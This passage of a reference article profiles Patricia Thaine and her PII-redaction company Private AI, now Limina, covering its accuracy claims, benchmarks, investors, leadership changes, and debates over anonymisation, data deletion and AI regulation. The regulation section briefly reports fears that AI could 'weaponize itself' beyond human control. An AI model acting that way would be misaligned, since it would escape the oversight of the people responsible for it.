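| 2026 press release, read as recall | 50 or fewer | 3,000–4,000 |
| "Less than half the error rate", if the others miss 3,000 | fewer than 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Company test, last run in October 2024 | 20–700 | 1,380–4,650 |

The company's test roughly supports the weaker claim, since even its worst result, 7%, is about half of the general tools' best, 13.8%. It supports 99.5% recall only on the easiest texts. However, the company was testing its own product with its own data and scoring software, which it shares with customers and "serious prospects". The test was a clear improvement on the company's 2021 comparison, which used 3,000 words in passages of 120 to 512 words, or at most 25 passages.

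The only outside review is from 2024. Private AI hired Armilla AI, a company that assesses and insures AI products, to test its model. Armilla AI's *Private AI’s PII Redaction Model* (2024) reports that the model passed every part of the assessment, did about equally well on names from different demographic groups, and was particularly good with direct identifiers such as email addresses. Armilla used its own data, Private AI's data and data from other sources. Its summary contains no error rates. Private AI's account adds that the model missed less than 1% in a test of 109,000 words, but this figure is again a share of all words.

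Armilla also arranged a warranty, backed by Swiss Re and two other insurers, that pays customers if the software underperforms. Insurers do not want to pay claims, so the warranty is some evidence that the software is good. The strength of that evidence depends on the error rate that triggers a payout, which neither company's announcement includes.

Independent tests of the general tools have produced results too varied for a single figure such as 60–70% to describe. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested four of them on a large collection of scanned documents. Presidio found 97% of the documents that contained a US Social Security number, Google's tool 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft's Azure service 70%. But seven of the eleven kinds of sensitive information in the study could not be detected by any of the four. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual test, Presidio found only 7% of the most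 sensitive details, while two general-purpose language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 74% and 77%.

Neither study included Private AI's software, and it does not seem to have been among the nine systems that Kuo, Soltan and colleagues tested in *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*. They used 3,650 records from a UK hospital group, and Microsoft's Azure service came first. That result is awkward for a company that sells to hospitals and rates general cloud tools far below its own, although Azure's medical de-identification service is more specialised than the tools in Limina's 2026 claim.

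Other sellers also publish comparisons, and their own products tend to rank first. *AI model benchmarks* puts Tonic.ai's product first, and *Clinical de-identification benchmarks 2026* (2026) does the same for John Snow Labs' product. The latter also shows how much scores depend on the choice of text. It gives Privacy Filter, a free model from OpenAI, an F1 score of 0.55 on clinical notes, while OpenAI reports 0.96 for the same model on a public benchmark. (F1 combines recall with the share of flagged items that really are personal.)

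OpenAI's Privacy Filter may be a more serious competitor than the tools Limina usually names. It uses context and runs on the customer's own machines, two of Limina's main selling points. But it recognises only eight categories, and OpenAI recommends human review and further training for medical, legal and financial work.

### Investors and customers

Private AI raised US$11.45 million in three rounds.

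| Round | Announced or received | Amount | Lead or main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | June 2020 | US$300,000 | Differential Ventures, Forum Ventures |
| Seed | September 2021 | US$3.15 million | M12, Forum Ventures |
| Series A | November 2022 | US$8 million | BDC Capital |

M12 is Microsoft's venture fund, so Microsoft has invested in a company that competes with its own Presidio and Azure. M12 invested again in the Series A. The astronaut Chris Hadfield was a smaller investor in the seed round. BDC Capital belongs to the Business Development Bank of Canada, a federal bank for entrepreneurs. It invested through its Thrive Venture Fund, which supports companies led by women.

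At the time of the Series A, the company had 25 staff in five countries. Private AI's *Perfecting privacy* (2022) reported that revenue had grown 80% per quarter for 18 months. Taken literally, that is a 34-fold increase. However, the company did not disclose the revenue itself, and a young company can grow that fast from very low revenue.

Two early customers explained publicly why they bought the software. AssemblyAI, which sells speech transcription, used it to remove card numbers and health information from transcripts. The founder of Rilla Voice said that after a side-by-side comparison his company could not go back to something like Amazon's Comprehend. Both statements appear in Private AI's own white paper, though they come from named people outside the company.

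The best-known customer in health care is Providence, a large American hospital system. According to HLTH, Providence has used the software since the company's early days to train chatbots for patients and physicians. Limina also names the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim as a customer. In August 2026 it claimed eight large customers in Japan, including the bank MUFG, SoftBank and the technology distributor Macnica. Macnica is at least partly a reseller, since Macnica's *Private AI* offers the software to Japanese businesses.

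### A new chief executive and a new name

In 2022 Thaine sold the software as a "privacy layer" for every industry. Graciano (2025) announced on 15 August in *PAI Goes All In on Healthcare and Life Sciences* that the company would narrow its focus to hospitals, digital health companies and medical research firms, which leave most of their data unused because it is in free text and other unstructured forms.

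The company announced Jonathan Niednagel as chief executive the same day. According to Graciano, he had more than two decades of experience expanding software companies and running their sales and marketing. He may already have worked there, because an old page on the company's website lists him, with his name misspelt, as chief operating officer and Thaine as chief executive.

Neither that announcement nor a second version, Graciano's *Private AI announces new CEO*, mentions Thaine or explains why she gave up the post. The timing suggests that the company wanted someone with Niednagel's commercial background to lead its move into health care, but the company has not said so. There is no public date for Thaine's appointment as chair. She was still writing for the company's blog in October 2025, and she had the new title by 27 April 2026.

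The company changed its name in the same period. Thaine still called it Private AI in her October 2025 blog post, but it appears as Limina in the April 2026 podcast. According to the podcast, the name changed because the old one kept attracting customers who wanted a large language model to run on their own premises, which the company does not sell.

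## Awards, press profiles and public arguments about personal data

Biographies of Thaine tend to mix her own awards with her company's, as does the list on her university page. The table lists the two separately.

| Honour | Year | Recipient | What it rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satchu Prize (NEXT Canada) | 2020 | Thaine | Performance in the programme and potential to lead |
| EY Women in Tech Award (NEXT Canada) | 2020 | Thaine | High-potential women who build technology companies and support their peers |
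| C100 fellowship | 2023 | Thaine | A place on a year-long mentoring programme |
| Maclean's Power List | 2024 | Thaine | "Trumpeting (and reducing) AI's dangers" |
| CB Insights AI 100 | 2022 | Private AI | "Most promising" AI start-ups |
| World Economic Forum Technology Pioneer | 2023 | Private AI | "Most promising" technology companies |
| Gartner Cool Vendor | 2023 | Private AI | Privacy products |
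| PICCASO Privacy Innovation Award | 2024 | Private AI | Innovation in privacy |

Thaine won two prizes from NEXT Canada, which trains entrepreneurs, when she finished its 2020 programme. According to BetaKit's *NEXT Canada names winners of 2020 virtual Venture Day* (2020), 80 ventures graduated that year, and NEXT Canada announced nine awards, two of them for its alumni. Fellow entrepreneurs voted for some of the winners, but BetaKit does not say who chose Thaine.

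Maclean's ranked Thaine ninth of ten in the AI category of *The Power List* (2024). The magazine mentioned her company's 2022 funding round and her Forbes opinion pieces about cyberbullying, plagiarism and children's privacy, but did not explain how it chose or ranked people. Her biographies call her one of the top 100 Canadians shaping the country, which is fair because the AI category is part of a list of 100.

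Thaine told TechFinitive that the World Economic Forum's award was the high point of the company's history so far. According to Private AI (2023), the Forum chose 100 companies from "hundreds of candidates", so each candidate's chances were not especially low. Both this award and the CB Insights list were for promise, so they are weak evidence of how well the software works.

### Profiles, interviews and a podcast

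Thaine's university page also lists about 60 pieces of media coverage from 2020 to early 2024. She labels a dozen of them "commentary", including a Forbes article with 20 tips on using rented data centres. Fifteen outlets ran the same press release about the 2021 funding round. Three articles from June 2023 share a headline about the World Economic Forum award and are probably the same text. Most of the rest are podcasts and interviews in which Thaine is the main source.

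In January 2021, three months after Private AI found its first customer, Forbes interviewed Thaine under the headline "This Startup Founder Sees A Data Privacy Reckoning On The Horizon". The Toronto Star covered the company in March 2024. *This Toronto company is working to keep our data private*, published by the Toronto innovation centre MaRS, has almost the same headline as the Star's article and may be the same interview. In the MaRS article, Thaine complained that Canada had too little high-risk capital and too few people who had taken a company from its second large funding round to the stock market. She also expected AI to make entry-level jobs harder to get.

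The University of Toronto's alumni profile is a reported article, though a friendly one, and it mistakenly attributes Amazon's Alexa to Microsoft. Thaine told the university that her company was "vertical agnostic", meaning it sold to every industry, and that the goal was "to be everywhere". The company reversed that policy in 2025, when it turned to health care.

Thaine also interviews people who work with difficult data, mostly in health care, on *The Data Frontier Podcast*. The first episode came out on 23 October 2025, and there were eight by February 2026. Her guests have included George Smitherman, a former Ontario health minister, and a data scientist from Zimbabwe who discussed training a model with only 500 chest X-rays. One of the first two guests was a product manager at Providence, her company's best-known health care customer.

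### Can data be anonymous?

Anonymisation is de-identification thorough enough to make re-identifying anyone extremely unlikely. Thaine used to doubt that it worked. In Private AI's *Data Anonymization* (2021), she wrote that she had "tremendous mistrust of anonymization" while studying homomorphic encryption. At the time, researchers were repeatedly in the headlines for re-identifying people in supposedly anonymous medical records.

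During her doctorate, Thaine studied cases in which researchers had identified records in supposedly anonymous datasets. She examined what had caused each case, what type of data it involved and how many records the researchers had identified. She concluded that most of the datasets had never been anonymous, because their publishers had removed the names but left in too many quasi-identifiers.

The most famous case concerns William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes how Latanya Sweeney, a doctoral student at MIT, bought the state's voter records for $20 and compared them with hospital records without names. Six voters in Cambridge had Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and only one lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney then mailed Weld his medical information. Thaine's essay wrongly links this story to a 2016 study of hospital data from Texas,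 but the case supports her point.

In a town of 10,000 people, most residents would have a unique combination of birth date and sex, because 80 years contain about 29,000 possible birth dates, or 58,000 combinations. If the hospital publishes the year of birth instead of the full date, there are only 160 combinations, and about 60 people share each one. One of the methods Thaine mentions, *k-anonymity*, requires every record to share its quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others.

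Each further detail shrinks the group. If the record also includes a disease that one resident in a hundred has, the patient will be the only match about half the time. TDWI's *Anonymized Data* (2019) reported a calculation by Rocher and colleagues that 15 demographic details would identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. An attacker would need to know those details already, but a long clinical note can easily contain 15 facts about a patient, many of which friends or colleagues would recognise.

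Thaine told MaRS that finding something out about a person used to be like looking for a needle in a haystack, and that AI makes it much easier to go through the hay. Genetic data are particularly hard to protect. Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* (2026) warns that models trained on such data can help to re-identify people, and potentially their relatives. A hospital can reduce a birth date to a year, but making a genome less precise in the same way would remove much of what researchers need.

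Thaine argues that the risk of re-identification should be measured and kept low, because it will never be zero. She cites a review by Khaled El Emam and colleagues of attacks on health data, which found only one successful attack on properly anonymised records, identifying 2 out of 15,000 people. The opinion article *The Anonymization Debate Should Be About Risk, Not Perfection* takes a similar position, so the view is not limited to software sellers.

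This argument can become circular, since anyone can defend anonymisation by declaring, after every successful attack, that the data had not been anonymous. The 15,000 records are better evidence because someone attacked data that met existing standards and mostly failed. However, both the review and Thaine's essay are older than ChatGPT, so they cannot show how well the same records would resist an attack today.

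### The 0.04% threshold

Thaine says the risk should stay below 0.04%, which would be 400 people in a database of a million patients. The figure appears in her 2021 essay and again in HLTH's summary of her April 2026 interview. The attack on the 15,000 records succeeded for 0.013%, about a third of that level.

In 2021 she called this the acceptable risk under Safe Harbor, without giving a source. Safe Harbor is one of two ways to de-identify health data under HIPAA, the American health privacy law. It lists the identifiers that an organisation must remove and sets no percentage. The other, Expert Determination, requires a specialist to find that the risk is "very small", which the law also doesn't define with a number.

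The figure probably began as Sweeney's estimate of how many people would still be identifiable in data that followed Safe Harbor. If so, it was never a legal limit. A company can still reasonably aim for it, but meeting it does not prove compliance with HIPAA.

An average can also hide large differences in risk between patients. An average risk of 0.04% across 10,000 patients could mean that all of them are equally hard to identify, or that 9,996 are safe and anyone could name the other four. The second is more likely in practice, and those four will tend to be people with rare diseases or unusual lives.

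The target is demanding for software that works on free text. Suppose 10,000 patients have one note each, with ten personal details per note. If the software misses 0.2% of the details, which is its best result in the company's own test, 200 remain. A 0.04% limit would allow no more than four patients to be identifiable from the remaining text. The software could meet that limit if the missed details are mostly ages and occupations, but not if they are full names.

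*Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off* (Schneider, Bailie and Iacobucci, 2025) argues that companies want a simple way to comply with the law, but that anonymisation cannot be one because somebody has to decide what to protect, how far the protection extends and how strong it must be. A hospital, for example, might measure risk per visit or per patient, and the records of a patient with 20 visits contain many more clues than the record of any single visit. Thaine seems to agree, since she told HLTH that the work needs statisticians and lawyers as well as engineers.

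### The case for standards

Thaine made her fullest argument about the law in December 2024, in *The Urgent Need for Data Minimization Standards*, a Cyber Defense Magazine article written with Kathrin Gardhouse, a lawyer at Private AI. Many privacy laws require *data minimisation*, which means collecting and keeping only the personal information needed for a task. Thaine and Gardhouse complained that the laws do not specify what this involves, which might be deleting card numbers from a call transcript or fully anonymising a medical database.

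They said this lets careless organisations remove a few names and call the result anonymous, and that when someone re-identifies the data, the public stops trusting careful organisations as well. They preferred ISO/IEC 27559, a voluntary international standard, to HIPAA in one respect, because the standard's appendix gives numerical thresholds for how identifiable data may be. They also wanted a standard for detection, since no accepted rule sets how much of the personal information in a text a program must find.

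Thaine and Gardhouse's best example is the Public Health Agency of Canada's use of location data from the telephone company Telus and other suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Thaine had once worked at the agency. People complained to the federal privacy commissioner, who applied a test from a 2008 court case: whether there was a "serious possibility" of identifying someone. According to Thaine and Gardhouse, the data passed because the organisations had scrambled the identifiers more than once, limited who could see the data, monitored its use and restricted exports. The same file would have been much riskier on a public website, so a standard has to cover who can access data as well as what the data contains.

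Thaine had a commercial interest in a strict standard for detection because it would help Private AI sell its detection software, which the article recommends at the end. But the gap the article describes is real. Private AI's own accuracy claims would be much easier to judge if every seller had to measure accuracy in the same way.

### Deleting data, and models that remember it

European and Californian law, among others, lets people ask a company to delete their personal data. In Private AI's *Why The Right To Be Forgotten Is Even Harder To Comply With* (2023), Thaine explained why deleting it is difficult even for a company that wants to comply. A customer's details may be in sign-up forms, emails, call recordings and files that employees have passed around. Some of these may not contain the customer's name, so a search for the name would miss them.

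Once a company has found all of a person's data, it still has to delete them, including the copies in its backups. When a computer deletes a file, it often just marks the space as free, and someone with the right tools can read the contents until new data overwrite them. Methods that reliably destroy data usually wipe a whole disk, which would also destroy every other customer's records. Thaine's workaround is to remove the one person's data, copy everything else to a second disk and then wipe the first. That is a lot of work for one request, and she concluded that companies should collect less data.

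Language models make the problem worse because training spreads what a model learns across its weights, leaving no file to delete. The European Data Protection Board has warned that personal data can remain in the weights even if the developers never meant the model to produce any. A model trained on the invented clinic's files might complete "Florence Hill, of Wawa, has" with her diagnosis. Thaine gave MaRS a real example, a South Korean relationship app that was trained on billions of conversations and began revealing users' names and other personal details to strangers.

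Thaine told The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast that many companies think they are safe if they run a model on their own computers. That keeps the data away from the model's supplier, but not from colleagues. If a hospital trains a chatbot on cancer patients' notes, anyone who isn't allowed to read the notes should not use the chatbot either. Removing personal details before training avoids the need for separate access rules for every model.

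Data can also leak while a company is using a model. Thaine discussed this in January 2025 on *Ensuring Privacy for Any LLM with Patricia Thaine*, a TWIML AI episode sponsored by Forum Ventures, one of her company's investors. She covered both the prompts that employees send to outside models and the embeddings that companies often store so that a chatbot can search their documents. Embeddings are lists of numbers, and an attacker can sometimes recover parts of the original text from them even though they look meaningless. A company that deletes a document but keeps its embedding may therefore not have deleted the information.

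### Regulating AI

In November 2023 Thaine published an article called *Thoughts on AI Regulation*, in which she called the demand for regulation to prevent rogue AI "so utterly absurd". She thought the same of pausing the development of large models for that purpose. Podcast host Debra Farber read some of the article aloud to her two months later.

Thaine reasoned that laws restrain only people who care about them. If it ever became possible to build an AI that could write harmful code and break into devices faster than humans could respond, a government or a large criminal organisation could build one too. The methods would spread through research and theft. She argued that the only real defence would be another AI that could protect systems at the same speed. When Farber objected that this was an arms race, Thaine replied that cybersecurity already is one.

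This argument is reasonable for criminals, but it doesn't cover accidents. Farber's show notes link to an essay on rogue AI by Yoshua Bengio. Maclean's, which ranked Bengio first on the list that had Thaine ninth, said he feared both that bad actors could weaponise AI and that AI could "weaponize itself". A law-abiding company could cause the second by mistake, and safety rules might prevent that. Thaine also said that computing power mattered most for building such a system. Advanced chips are physical goods that few companies can make, so governments have a better chance of controlling them than of controlling ideas.

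Thaine was much more supportive of laws about present harms. She called the GDPR "wishful" because much of the technology needed to comply with it did not exist, but she meant this partly as praise, since the law had pushed companies to develop that technology. She hoped that AI laws would likewise push companies to develop ways to explain models' decisions and reduce bias, and would steer developers away from uses such as public surveillance. She expected these laws to change little for personal information, because data protection law already covered most of it.
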